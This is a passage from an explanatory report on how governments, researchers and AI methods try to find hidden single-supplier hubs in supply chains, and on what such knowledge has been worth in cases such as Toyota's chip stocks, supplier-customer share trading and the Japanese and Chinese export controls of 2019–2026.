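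Laws in the EU and Japan provide for similar mapping. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 requires the European Commission to map the Union's chip sector. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 requires large makers of certain products, such as batteries, to trace the strategic raw materials in those products at least every three years. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets ministries ask companies about the supply of designated goods, including chips and permanent magnets, though companies need only make an effort to answer. These laws can overcome some of the secrecy that Toyota met, but they depend on companies knowing their lower-tier suppliers.

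### Why official statistics miss the plant

Governments have records of nearly everything that crosses their borders, but customs officials sort these records by product codes that are too broad to isolate a critical part. In the Harmonized System, the international list of codes for traded goods, a microcontroller for a car shares its six-digit code with processors for phones and servers. The U.S. Commerce Department advises treating chips as many different products, each with its own supply chain.

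Suppose a country imports $10 billion of goods a year under this code from five countries, with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. The Herfindahl index is

0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 0.23,

which corresponds to 4.4 suppliers of equal size. The $10 billion includes $50 million of engine microcontrollers, all from one plant. At $5 each, that is 10 million chips, one for every car the country builds in a year. For these chips alone the index is 1. If the plant closes, imports under the code fall by 0.5 percent, which is too little to stand out from ordinary monthly changes, and once stocks run out the country can build no cars.

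A separate code for car microcontrollers would not solve the problem. Customs records often give the country where a chip was packaged, not where its circuits were made. If the plant sends its wafers to packaging firms in Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand in shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the index for microcontrollers is about 0.35, as if there were nearly three independent suppliers. Chips that arrive inside finished control units fall under another code.

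Input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, are coarser still. The most detailed American table divides the economy into about 400 industries and puts all chipmakers in one. Its entry for carmakers' spending on chips is a total, so it is the same whether the chips come from one plant or a hundred. The entry also omits most of the chips in cars, because carmakers' suppliers buy them.

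Confidentiality rules hide some hubs from public statistics. Statistical agencies usually withhold a figure that would let readers work out one company's business, so a product with a single maker may have no published figure at all. The US Geological Survey prints a W in place of the withheld figure. Analysts can treat the W as a clue, but it doesn't show how large the dependence is or who the buyers are.

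Trade figures reveal a hub when it supplies a large share of a whole commodity, as Ras Laffan does with helium. To find a hub that makes a specialised part, an analyst needs records of individual firms, such as the Hungarian tax data described earlier. Those records don't include the products, so researchers try to fill in the missing links with algorithms.

### How many firms can see past their direct suppliers

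Software vendors publish many surveys on this question, but they profit from alarming answers. The best independent evidence comes from a survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent in January 2024 to what it calls a representative sample of US industry. The survey was compulsory under the Defense Production Act and covered how much American companies relied on mature chips from Chinese foundries. The bureau's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, published that December, found that about half of the companies could not tell whether their products contained any such chips.

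In 2021 the chipmakers knew who their customers were but would not name them. Companies were legally required to answer in 2024, but many did not have the information. A government can require companies to disclose what they know, but it cannot map a supply network unless they also have the information it needs.

The survey covers only chips, and the bureau ran it to support a policy of reducing reliance on Chinese ones, so it had some interest in finding a problem. But the question was easy, because a company that had found a single Chinese-made chip in its products could answer yes without knowing where the others came from. Probably well below half of the companies could therefore have named every foundry that made chips for their products, and a company that cannot name its foundries cannot find out which of its suppliers rely on the same one.

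## How well can AI methods find hidden suppliers?

Many companies cannot name the factories behind the chips in their products, so asking them will not produce a complete map. Researchers have tried to estimate the missing links from other data, but they have little data to start from. *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) adds up the firms in the main data sets on supplier relations and reaches fewer than 3 million, under 1 percent of the world's firms. The commercial database FactSet covered about 16.4 percent of world output in 2014, according to *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023).

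Commercial databases also cover hubs poorly. Fessina and colleagues point out that these databases depend on a rule requiring companies to report customers that bring in at least 10 percent of their revenue. A plant with hundreds of small customers may have none to report.

### Link prediction

Link prediction uses known supplier relations to estimate which unrecorded ones probably exist. Researchers describe pairs of firms with numbers, such as the firms' sizes and the distance between them, and mark whether one sells to the other. A program learns from these examples to score new pairs.

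In 2018 Brintrup and colleagues tried this on the suppliers of Jaguar, Saab and Volvo, using MarkLines, a commercial database of the car industry. They designed four measures by hand, such as how far the products one firm makes overlap with those the other buys. In 2022 Kosasih and Brintrup replaced the measures with a graph neural network, a program that learns directly from the pattern of links. It scores a pair of firms in four steps:

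1. Take the two firms and all their known partners.
2. Give each firm in this small network a list of numbers that depends on how many links separate it from the pair.
3. Update each firm's numbers several times by combining them with those of its neighbours.
4. Average the results and convert them into a probability that one firm of the pair supplies the other.

The program learns the patterns that usually surround a real link. If most buyers of one company's pistons also buy another company's piston rings, the program would give the second company a high score as a possible supplier to a piston buyer with no recorded source of rings.

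Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen pair with no link. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table uses figures from Mungo and colleagues' review. Brintrup co-authored both the review and the two car-industry studies, so the review is not an independent check on them.

| Method and training data | Tested on | AUROC |
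|---|---|---|
| Four hand-made measures, car industry | Same database | About 0.8 |
| Graph neural network, car industry | Same database | About 0.95 |
| Graph neural network, clients of a large Asian bank | Same bank | 0.94–0.95 |
| Firms' sales, industry and location | Same data set | 0.91–0.95 |
| The same, trained on some countries in FactSet | Other countries in FactSet | Above 0.75 |
| The same, trained on FactSet | Ecuador's tax records | Much lower |

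Models work best on the data they were trained on. FactSet covers mainly large firms in rich countries, while Ecuador's tax records cover firms of all sizes in a developing economy, and a model trained on either did badly on the other. Mungo and colleagues suggest training on tax records from several countries, since these records have very similar statistical properties in every country studied, but few researchers have access to more than one country's records.

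The car-industry scores are even weaker evidence of how well models find lower-tier suppliers. Fessina, Zaccaria and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern-detection in the global automotive industry*, cleaned the MarkLines data and were left with 301 carmakers, 5,725 suppliers and no links between suppliers. Some carmakers had only one recorded supplier, so the data were also incomplete. Kosasih and Brintrup may have prepared their version differently, but a test on data like these mostly measures how well a model guesses a carmaker's direct suppliers, which the carmaker already knows.

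The usual test is also too easy. Researchers remove some recorded links at random and check whether the model finds them, but the links missing from a real map are often ones that firms chose to keep secret. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) examines leaked records of offshore companies, whose owners hide their connections. A trained graph neural network and a more elaborate predictor had the same limit in recovering concealed links, and the apparent exceptions came from faulty evaluation. Parts makers hide their suppliers less thoroughly than shell company owners hide their connections, so the limit may be less severe in supply chains.

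### Why most predicted links can be wrong

A buyer cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.95 how many of the predicted links are real. Suppose 10,000 firms have 100,000 true links among them. Each firm could sell to any of the other 9,999, which makes about 100 million possible links. A model that finds 95 percent of the true links and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other pairs returns 95,000 true links and about 1 million false ones, so only about 9 percent of its predictions are right.

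This example is generous, because a model with those error rates would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.97. The problem is the rarity of true links. The table applies the same error rates to networks of different density.

| Network | Possible links | True links | Predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs | – | Half | 99% |
| MarkLines car database | 1.7 million | 26,535 | 60% |
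| The example | 100 million | 100,000 | 9% |
| Ecuador's tax records | 3.7 billion | 2.2 million | 5% |

Published tests often resemble the top row. Researchers discard most of the unlinked pairs, partly because a program trained on the full set tends to predict "no link" for nearly every pair. If they do this before setting aside the test data, the scores come out too high. This most affects the F-score, which combines precision, the share of predicted links that are right, with recall, the share of true links found. Between the top row and the example, the F-score falls from 0.97 to 0.16 with no change in the model. Three Japanese systems for recommending business partners scored between 0.80 and 0.85, all on test sets with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. The AUROC barely changes with the proportion of linked pairs, so it is good for comparing studies but does not reveal this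 problem.

A buyer can do much better by considering only plausible pairs. Suppose a carmaker wants to know which of 30 chip plants supply its 200 electronics suppliers, and 400 of the 6,000 possible links exist. At the same error rates, a model would find 380 of the real links and predict 56 false ones, so 87 percent of its predictions would be right. The error rates would get worse, though, because the narrower set leaves out nearly all the easy cases. Ruling out a link between a chip plant and a bakery is easy, but working out which of two similar chip plants supplies a maker of control units is much harder.

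Information on what each firm makes therefore matters a great deal, which Mungo and colleagues call the clearest lesson of the research they reviewed. Progress since then has been modest. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a survey from June 2026, describes supply chains as a promising use of graph neural networks that still has few established benchmarks.

### Reconstruction from totals

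Researchers can work without any known links if they have totals, such as each firm's sales and what each industry buys from every other. Countless networks fit the same totals. Maximum-entropy methods assign each possible network a probability in a way that assumes nothing beyond the totals. In the simplest version, the expected sales from firm *i* to firm *j* are

sales of *i* × purchases of *j* ÷ total trade.

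This would predict that a bakery buys microcontrollers, so better versions work industry by industry. If a chipmaker has 40 percent of the chip industry's sales and a control-unit maker spends $10 million on chips, the method sets the expected purchases from that chipmaker at $4 million. It then generates many possible networks. The two firms trade in some and not in others, but their trade averages $4 million across all of them.

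Fessina and colleagues' study of Ecuador, described earlier, mainly tested these methods. Using the country's 2008 tax records, they reconstructed the supply network from totals and calculated every firm's systemic risk index in both the real and reconstructed networks. When they used each firm's purchases from each industry, the two sets of values had a correlation of about 0.8, and the method identified seven of the ten riskiest firms. A version that used only each firm's total purchases and the flows between industries did about as well. Ignoring industries lowered the correlation to 0.7.

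Seven out of ten is impressive for a method that needs no list of who supplies whom. But it did need the true number of links in each industry, a figure most countries don't have. The researchers also kept only transactions above $22,300, which removed 94 percent of the links and probably many cheap but essential parts. Like the Hungarian study, both versions assume that every firm makes what is typical of its industry. Two microcontroller plants with equal sales would look alike, even if only one made chips that no rival could copy.

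A reconstructed network can also have accurate links and still misrepresent the effects of a disruption. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* estimates the value of each transaction in Ecuador when the links are known. Mungo and colleagues report a similarity of 0.93 between the estimated and actual values, where 1 is a perfect match, but only about 0.5 for the measure of how strongly each firm's troubles affect the whole economy.

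The newest work in this family generates artificial firms instead of identifying real ones. In *Synthetic supply networks*, Ng, Mungo and colleagues (2026) use only public data to create an artificial version of Hungary's 2015 economy, with 100,000 firms and 3.8 million links, an average of 38 customers per firm. The network reproduces the country's input–output table and the typical distribution of firm sizes. It has too few clusters of firms that all trade with one another, with a clustering score of 0.10 against 0.19 to 0.28 in real networks, and too few pairs of firms that both buy from and sell to each other. Economists can use such networks to test models without seeing confidential records, but not to look up a real plant.

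### Growth, phone and payment data

Trading partners tend to grow and shrink together. *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics* (2023) uses this pattern to look for links in FactSet. The sales growth of linked firms was more similar on average than that of random pairs, and the similarity weakened with distance along the supply chain. But many unlinked firms also grow and shrink together, so the method reached an F-score of only 0.2 to 0.3 and did not always beat random guesses. It seems particularly unsuited to finding hubs, because a hub's customers have little reason to move together until it fails, and by then they would discover it anyway.

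Phone records are more informative. The study of mobile phone data mentioned earlier, from an unnamed European country, compared calls between companies with a survey in which companies named their ten most important suppliers and customers. Two firms that talked for more than 30 seconds a day on average had about a 90 percent chance of being business partners. Calls do not show which firm is the seller, so the researchers assigned the direction at random, with odds based on how much each industry sells to the other. They had no complete network to compare with, so their main check was that the distribution of risk among firms resembled Hungary's, which does not show that they had found the right firms.

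Bank records show the direction and amount of each payment. But a bank sees only its own clients' payments, and not every payment is for supplies. Payments to a distributor also don't show which plant made the parts.

### Reading company websites

Language models can extract supplier relations that somebody has written down. Earlier programs read news articles, and the best in Mungo and colleagues' review reached an F-score of 0.81. News covers mostly prominent firms, however. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, turned to what companies in the semiconductor industry publish about themselves:

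1. They selected 21,245 companies from the business database ORBIS whose descriptions contained words such as "semiconductor" or "wafer". Of these, 8,538 had websites of their own.
2. They collected 170 million archived pages from these sites for the years 2015 to 2025.
3. They kept pages that linked to another company on the list and contained a word such as "supply" or "partner", which left about 200,000.
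4. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each page and returned a digit for who supplied or owned whom, for a partnership, or for no clear relationship.

The last step cost about $130. The result was a network of more than 1,300 firms, with 3,340 links in 2024.

People then checked 100 pages by hand. They found that 88 percent of the relationships the model reported were correct (precision 0.884) and that it had found 70 percent of the relationships on the pages (recall 0.704), for an F-score of 0.784. It got the type and direction fully right on 65 percent of the pages. Köse and colleagues cite an earlier system for electronics supply chains with a precision of about 0.83 but a recall below 0.20.

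These scores imply that the model found 38 relationships, missed 16 and invented 5. Köse and colleagues balanced the sample so that pages without an identified relationship would not dominate it. Those pages are presumably much more common in the full set of 200,000, so at least one of the two scores would probably be lower there. For example, the model missed a relationship on 16 of the 57 pages where it reported none. If it reported none on 90 percent of all pages and missed a relationship on the same share of them, its recall would be about 26 percent.

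Recall here also covers only the supplier relations stated on the pages, and most relations never appear on a website. Tax records show 30 to 50 links per firm, compared with about four in this network, although they include suppliers outside the chip industry.

A comparison with the commercial database S&P Capital IQ gives a sense of how many supply links are missing. Among the 493 companies found in both sources, S&P listed 3,031 supply links and the websites listed 1,692, but only 380 links appeared in both. That overlap is more than twice what chance would produce, so both sources contain real information.

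Ecologists estimate how many species live in a habitat from incomplete samples, and *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web--Knowledge--Web Pipeline* (2026) discusses their methods in connection with supplier searches. The two lists contain 3,031 and 1,692 links, with 380 in common. The simplest calculation for two samples gives 3,031 × 1,692 ÷ 380, or about 13,500 links among the 493 companies. Together the lists contain 4,343, about a third of that estimate. Both lists favour well-known relationships, which makes the estimate too low, while any false links make it too high.

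A technical fault left TSMC's pages out of the archive. Köse and colleagues noticed only because everyone in the industry knows TSMC, and they added its press releases separately. Nobody would notice if an obscure supplier were missing. The network also treats all of Samsung as one firm because its businesses share a website, so it cannot show which plant makes a chip. GPT-4o-mini, which read the pages, is a small model from 2024. Current models would probably read them more accurately, but they can't extract a relationship that no page mentions.

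### AI agents that search for suppliers

An AI agent can search for evidence instead of reading a fixed set of pages. In *Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a planning program breaks a question into tasks, and other programs search the web, draw conclusions and add firms and links to a map. The planner then directs new searches at the least certain parts of the map until the uncertainty stops falling.

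The system was tested on 80 questions with answers that people had compiled and checked. In the hardest group, it had to combine little-known facts from several sources. One question, which comes close to a search for a hub, asked for all Procter & Gamble hair products that contain both panthenol and biotin, and for the suppliers these products share.

| System | Obscure single facts: correct answers | Obscure multi-step questions: score for the map |
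|---|---|---|
| Helicase | 100% | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without web search | 55% | 0.63 |
| Two simpler search agents | 35–45% | 0.32–0.39 |

Helicase cost between $0.20 and $0.45 per question, and Long and colleagues say it takes minutes to do what would take an analyst weeks. Their test does not show how a leading model with a search tool would have done, because the strongest rival model could not search the web and the simpler agents that could search used a weaker model, Qwen3-235B. Long and colleagues also wrote the questions themselves, with only 20 in each group. Helicase answered all the obscure single-fact questions correctly but found suitable sources for only 65 percent of them, which matters to a buyer who has to check the answers.

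The system also scores its uncertainty about each fact, from 0 for certain to 1 for completely uncertain, and multiplies the scores as evidence accumulates. Three rounds of searches that each score 0.4 reduce the uncertainty to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. This is reasonable if the searches are independent, but if several websites have copied the same mistaken article, the system will give the mistake a very low uncertainty score. Long and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that somebody could cause the same error deliberately by planting false claims on several sites. They describe the estimates as calibrated, which is an overstatement, because on the hardest questions the system's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

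When asked which Tesla components use Australian lithium, Helicase produced a map of 28 items and 45 links, from the mines through refiners and battery makers to the cars. The uncertainty was below 0.10 for links between Tesla's factories and products but above 0.30 for links between mines and refiners. As with Toyota's database, the information was poorest in the lower tiers.

### Learning from private records

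The best records of who buys what are in companies' own systems. Federated learning can train a model on these records without collecting them in one place. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a coordinator, which combines them and sends back the updated model. *Privacy-Preserving Graph Machine Learning from Data to Computation* (2023) describes versions for network data, and *A Comprehensive Data-centric Overview of Federated Graph Learning* (2025) cites a graph neural network built this way for sharing supply-chain data.

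There is little evidence yet that federated learning works across a whole industry. According to *PA-CFL* (2025), most case studies of it in supply chains use data from suppliers in one region rather than the highly varied data of global markets. The trained model may also leak information, and *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* cites two studies on extracting private links from graph neural networks. Ng and colleagues note that federated methods still require access to confidential data, so somebody has to persuade the companies to take part.

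Companies may be able to find a hub without a prediction. If the three makers of control units in the earlier example each entered the plant that makes their microcontrollers, an encrypted calculation could show that one plant supplies all three without identifying the companies. This calculation is simpler than training a neural network, but each company would have to know the plant and be willing to enter it truthfully.

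### From a link to a dependence

All these methods estimate, in some form, whether A sells to B. A hub exists only if B has no other source for the part, which is a much stronger claim.

A supply chain map can show several suppliers for a type of part even when a company has only one source for each specific part. For example, a control-unit maker might buy microcontrollers from Renesas, NXP and Infineon, but use one company's chip for engines, another's for brakes and the third's for airbags, with separate software written for each. It would then have a single source for each chip. Early link-prediction models could not show this because they predicted only one type of relation, as *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Generative AI* (2024) notes. Later models distinguish several types, but few data sets record the individual part.

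Errors also do more harm when the question is whether a second source exists. If a map contains 70 percent of the true links, a buyer with two sources for a part will appear to have only one in 42 percent of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the map will show many false hubs. False links can hide a real hub. If a buyer has one true source, and a model has a 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting each of 100 other possible suppliers, there is a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the map will show at least one false alternative.

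The Procter & Gamble question illustrates the first kind of error. Helicase found two suppliers of panthenol, and Long and colleagues suggest that a manager could respond by looking for a third. But the company may already have a third supplier that no website mentions.

*C-MAG* (2025) predicts which manufacturers can make which products, using descriptions and pictures as well as known links. A list of possible makers is useful to a buyer who needs a replacement, but it doesn't show whether any of them has spare capacity or how long qualification would take.

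### What no public document contains

Long and colleagues exclude private contracts, secret product formulas, classified agreements and informal relationships from their test because no web search could find them. For hidden hubs, this list should also include which production line a buyer has qualified, how many weeks of stock it holds, and whether its supplier has prepared another site. Companies usually have these facts in their files, so an AI system with permission to read the files could find them, but an outsider could at best guess.

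Other facts are not recorded anywhere. Rivals could compare records and discover that they depend on the same plant, but they still would not know how long the plant would take to recover, or how long a competitor would take to copy its product, because nobody has tried. Even Renesas misjudged how long it would take to repair its own plant at Naka.

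## What has knowing about a hub been worth?

A map of a supply chain shows who depends on a hub, but controlling the hub requires owning the plant or having legal authority over it. To deny the plant's output to others, a government also needs export licences, customs officers who can stop goods travelling through a third country, and a willingness to lose the sales. An actor with only a map can protect itself or trade on what it knows, but it cannot cut off supply to the plant's other customers.

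### Toyota's chips in 2021

Toyota's chip stocks are the best-documented benefit of a map. Toyota used its search after the 2011 earthquake to list about 1,500 parts to stock or find alternatives for, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Chips were high on the list. Toyota then required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on the time from order to delivery, as Shirouzu reported in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*. Denso, Renesas, TSMC and chip traders held the stock, and Toyota paid for it by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers every year. The plan also called for several suppliers of the same part, according to Fortune (2021).

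In February 2021 Honda and Nissan said they would sell 250,000 fewer cars by the end of March, largely because of a chip shortage. A day later Toyota said it expected no disruption in the near term. Its audio supplier Harman had been short of some chips since November, but its agreement with Toyota required it to keep at least four months' supply. Toyota warned its suppliers that plants in the Czech Republic, Turkey and Britain might have to stop, but a month later only the Czech plant had stopped.

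The advantage ended in August. On the 19th, Toyota cut its planned September output of just under 900,000 cars by 40 percent, according to DW's *Toyota cuts production amid chip shortage, COVID* (2021). Three weeks later it cut another 70,000 cars from September and 330,000 from October. Toyota attributed these further cuts to COVID-19 outbreaks at suppliers in Southeast Asia as well as the tighter supply of chips, in *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021). It built only 500,000 to 600,000 cars in each of the two months, and planned 850,000 to 900,000 for November.

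Most of Toyota's rivals had begun cutting output in January, so Toyota gained about seven months. Its stocks alone would not have lasted that long, but chips kept arriving. If deliveries had fallen by half, four months' stock would have lasted eight. Toyota lowered its output forecast for the year to March 2022 from 9.3 million cars to 9 million, and later to 8.5 million, so the stocks delayed much of the loss but did not prevent it. The delay still helped, because Toyota had cars to sell when its competitors were short of them. In 2021 it sold more vehicles in the United States than General Motors, which had led that market since 1931.

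It is harder to say how much of this came from the map. Renesas had urged all its customers to build up stocks, and every carmaker knew about Naka. Toyota was also large enough to make its suppliers keep the stock, and it understood chips better than most rivals because it had made its own microcontrollers for three decades before transferring the plant to Denso in 2019. Shirouzu relied on four unnamed people at Toyota and in the chip business, who may have had an interest in praising the arrangement.

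But a map makes stocks much cheaper. The carmaker in the earlier example builds 5,000 cars a week, each with one critical $5 microcontroller. A 17-week stock of that chip costs $425,000, plus perhaps $40,000 a year to finance and store. Without the stock, the carmaker's expected loss was $2.8 million a year. If it did not know which chip was critical and stocked 50 kinds at the same price, it would need more than $21 million of chips.

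### Trading on a list of customers

The stock market offers a cleaner test, because share prices show how quickly other people act on the same information. American companies must name their largest customers. Cohen and Frazzini (2008), in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, used these disclosures to identify 11,484 pairs of listed suppliers and customers between 1980 and 2004. They then tested a simple trading strategy:

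1. At the start of each month, calculate how the shares of each supplier's main customers performed in the month before.
2. Rank the suppliers by that figure and divide them into five groups.
3. Buy the suppliers whose customers did best, and sell short those whose customers did worst. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls.)
4. Repeat the following month.

If investors had already taken the customers' news into account, the strategy should have earned only a normal reward for risk. It earned 1.55 percent a month more than that, or 18.6 percent a year. Adjusting further for the suppliers' own past returns and for how easily their shares traded reduced the figure to 1.24 percent a month.

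Coastcast, for example, made golf club heads and sold half of them to Callaway. In June 2001 Callaway warned of poor earnings, and its shares fell by 30 percent in two days. Coastcast's share price did not move, and analysts left their forecasts alone. Six weeks later Coastcast reported a loss. An investor who had sold Coastcast's shares short on Callaway's news would have made 20 percent in two months. On average, suppliers' shares made about 60 percent of their adjustment in the month of the customers' news and the rest over the next six months. The delay was longer where few mutual funds owned both companies, which supports the idea that investors were not paying attention.

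The effect has since shrunk. Pinchuk (2023), in *Customer Momentum*, repeated the test with ten groups instead of five. For 2005 to 2018, the monthly return was 0.6 percent, down from 1.5 percent, when every company counted equally. When companies counted by market value, it was also 0.6 percent, down from 1.3 percent, and no longer statistically significant. These declines of 60 and 54 percent are close to the average decline of 58 percent after publication that McLean and Pontiff (2016) found for 97 published predictors of share returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*.

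Investors who read the research probably removed much of the profit by trading on it, as Pinchuk suggests. The timing is imperfect evidence for this, since his later period starts three years before the article appeared in print. His samples are also small, so a real effect could have gone undetected by chance.

Another reason for doubt is that investors might have gained much of the value without the customer list. Ali and Hirshleifer (2018), in *Shared Analyst Coverage*, linked companies that the same stock analysts follow. A strategy based on those links earned 1.68 percent a month, and once they accounted for that strategy, the customer list added nothing significant.

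None of these studies measured how much a trader could earn from a map of hidden hubs. The published lists cover only large direct customers, so they would miss many hubs. Trading on a hub's failure would also depend on news traveling the other way, from the failed supplier to its customers. Cohen and Frazzini say they found a delay in that direction too, but do not give the figures. A trader who alone knew about a hub might earn more than their strategy did, until other people learned of it.

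### Weaponised interdependence

A government with authority over a hub can use it against others as well as to protect itself. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs because businesses want efficiency and scale, and that states can use those hubs for coercion. They describe two effects. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone, lets a state collect the information that passes through a hub. The chokepoint effect lets it limit or penalise others' use of the hub.

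A state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub to use either effect, as well as suitable laws and institutions at home. States that share hubs may have to act together.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that banks use to send one another payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the September 11 attacks, the American government obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions.

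The internet is their contrasting case. Most intercontinental traffic runs through about 300 cables, and many of the largest online companies are American, so the United States could collect a great deal of information without its allies' consent. But it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's exclusion, so it had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect.

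Farrell and Newman studied finance and communications, mention manufacturing supply chains only in passing, and exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers. Their condition about jurisdiction still applies to factories. The Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's head office but not over the plant in Dongguan, so its order could not keep the chips shipping.

### How much a hub's controller can demand

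Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turned this kind of power into an economic model. A hegemon, meaning a country such as the United States or China, has no legal control over foreign firms and governments. It can only offer them a choice between complying with a demand and losing access to what it controls. The limit on its power is what economists call a participation constraint. In its simplest form, the target complies if

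cost of complying ≤ value with access − value without access,

or, in symbols, C ≤ Vₐ − V₀. The right-hand side is the most that the hegemon can make the target give up, whether in money, trade restrictions or political concessions.

Suppose a foreign government controls the microcontroller plant in the earlier example. Losing access would cost the carmaker 14 weeks of production, or $140 million in profit, so it should accept any demand that costs less than this. If it holds 17 weeks of stock instead of 6, it would lose only 3 weeks of production, and the most it should concede falls to $30 million.

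Threats work best in combination. If the same government could also cut the carmaker off from a payment system, costing the carmaker another $50 million, and the two losses add up, the government could enforce a demand costing $170 million, which neither threat could do alone. Clayton and colleagues therefore find that a hegemon does best to punish a refusal through as many relationships as it can. The most useful inputs for threats have many users, high value to the target and poor substitutes.

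Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, add that a country's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply. Suppose a target spends $10 million a year on an input, and buyers substitute between suppliers with an elasticity of 5. By the standard constant-elasticity formula, losing suppliers with 85 percent of the market would cost the target about $6.1 million a year, and losing suppliers with 95 percent would cost it $11.1 million. So a rival source that reduced the dominant country's share from 95 to 85 percent would cut that country's power nearly in half. This assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at today's prices, which they usually can't do within a few months.

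In their estimates, American power depends heavily on financial services and Chinese power almost entirely on manufacturing. They used trade and production data for whole industries, so their estimates would miss a single critical plant. They also argue that a hegemon can gain by promising to limit its own coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives.

In the first model, everyone knows what everyone else stands to lose, so targets comply and the hegemon does not need to carry out its threat. But real governments carry out such threats, perhaps because the two sides disagree about how much damage they would cause. A hidden hub may be especially hard to use in quiet bargaining, because a target that does not know it depends on a plant has no reason to fear losing it.

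### Japan's three chemicals

On 4 July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to export three chemicals to South Korea: photoresists, very pure hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning chips, and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Each application could take up to 90 days. South Korea bought over 90 percent of its imported photoresist and polyimide from Japan, and about 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride.

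Japan said it was worried about how South Korea handled sensitive goods. Most observers linked the move to South Korean court rulings in 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had used as forced labour during the Second World War. If Japan was responding to the rulings, it gained nothing for more than three years. The South Korean government did not set them aside. It complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement, while South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods.

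No South Korean chip factory is known to have stopped. Japan never banned the exports, and it approved a first shipment of photoresist in August 2019. Chipmakers also bought photoresist made in Belgium by a Japanese company's joint venture. Two South Korean companies, Soulbrain and SK Materials, expanded or began production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride within a year. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Japan still supplied about 80 percent of South Korea's imports in 2022.

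In March 2023 a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a South Korean foundation would pay the compensation, and Japan lifted the controls the same month. The controls may have given him another reason to settle, but he had campaigned on better relations with Japan, and by then his country's chipmakers had operated under the licences for nearly four years.

The participation constraint explains the failure fairly well. Overriding its own supreme court would have been very damaging for the South Korean government, while delayed deliveries did the country's chipmakers little harm. Japan could have done more harm by refusing licences altogether, but this would also have hurt its own chemical companies and every buyer of South Korean memory chips. Even under the milder restrictions, Japanese producers lost most of their hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea.

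### China's licences, 2023–2026

China began with gallium and germanium, two metals used in fast chips, radar and infrared optics. It makes about 98 percent of the world's newly produced gallium and over half of its germanium. In July 2023, a few days after the Netherlands tightened its controls on chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters of the two metals would need licenses. Recorded exports nearly stopped for two months and then resumed at a lower level. In December 2024, a day after new American restrictions on chip exports, China banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States.

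These measures brought China little visible gain. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Prices outside China more than doubled, but buyers used stocks and recycled metal. They also found ways around the ban, as American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped within months. Japan, Australia and the United States agreed to back a gallium plant in Western Australia that would supply about a tenth of world demand. China suspended its ban for one year in November 2025.

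Rare earths produced a very different result. On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers halted lines. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve licences faster, and the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics. By August magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

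In October 2025 China went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even traces of its rare earths. Three weeks later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended for a year the ownership rule that had applied to Nexperia. The licensing system from April stayed in place.

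The magnets may not have won these concessions alone. China had also stopped buying American soybeans, and both governments wanted a truce. But the timing is hard to explain without the magnets, and the Americans gave up controls they had described as matters of national security.

China has had less success when it demanded that a government change its political position. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to buyers that could strengthen Japan's armed forces. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. She had not withdrawn the remark when her party won a large majority in February.

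| Controls | What the exporter withheld | Visible gain | How fast buyers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2019 | Quick licences, but few shipments | None for over three years | About a year for hydrogen fluoride, only partly for photoresist |
| China, gallium and germanium, 2023–2025 | Most exports for two months, then all sales to the US | None clear | Stocks and detours within months, new plants in years |
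| China, rare earths, April 2025 | Most magnets for about two months | Looser American limits on software and ethane | Hardly at all before exports resumed |
| China, rare earths, October 2025 | Nothing yet, since the rules were not fully in force | Lower tariff, ownership rule suspended | No time to adapt |

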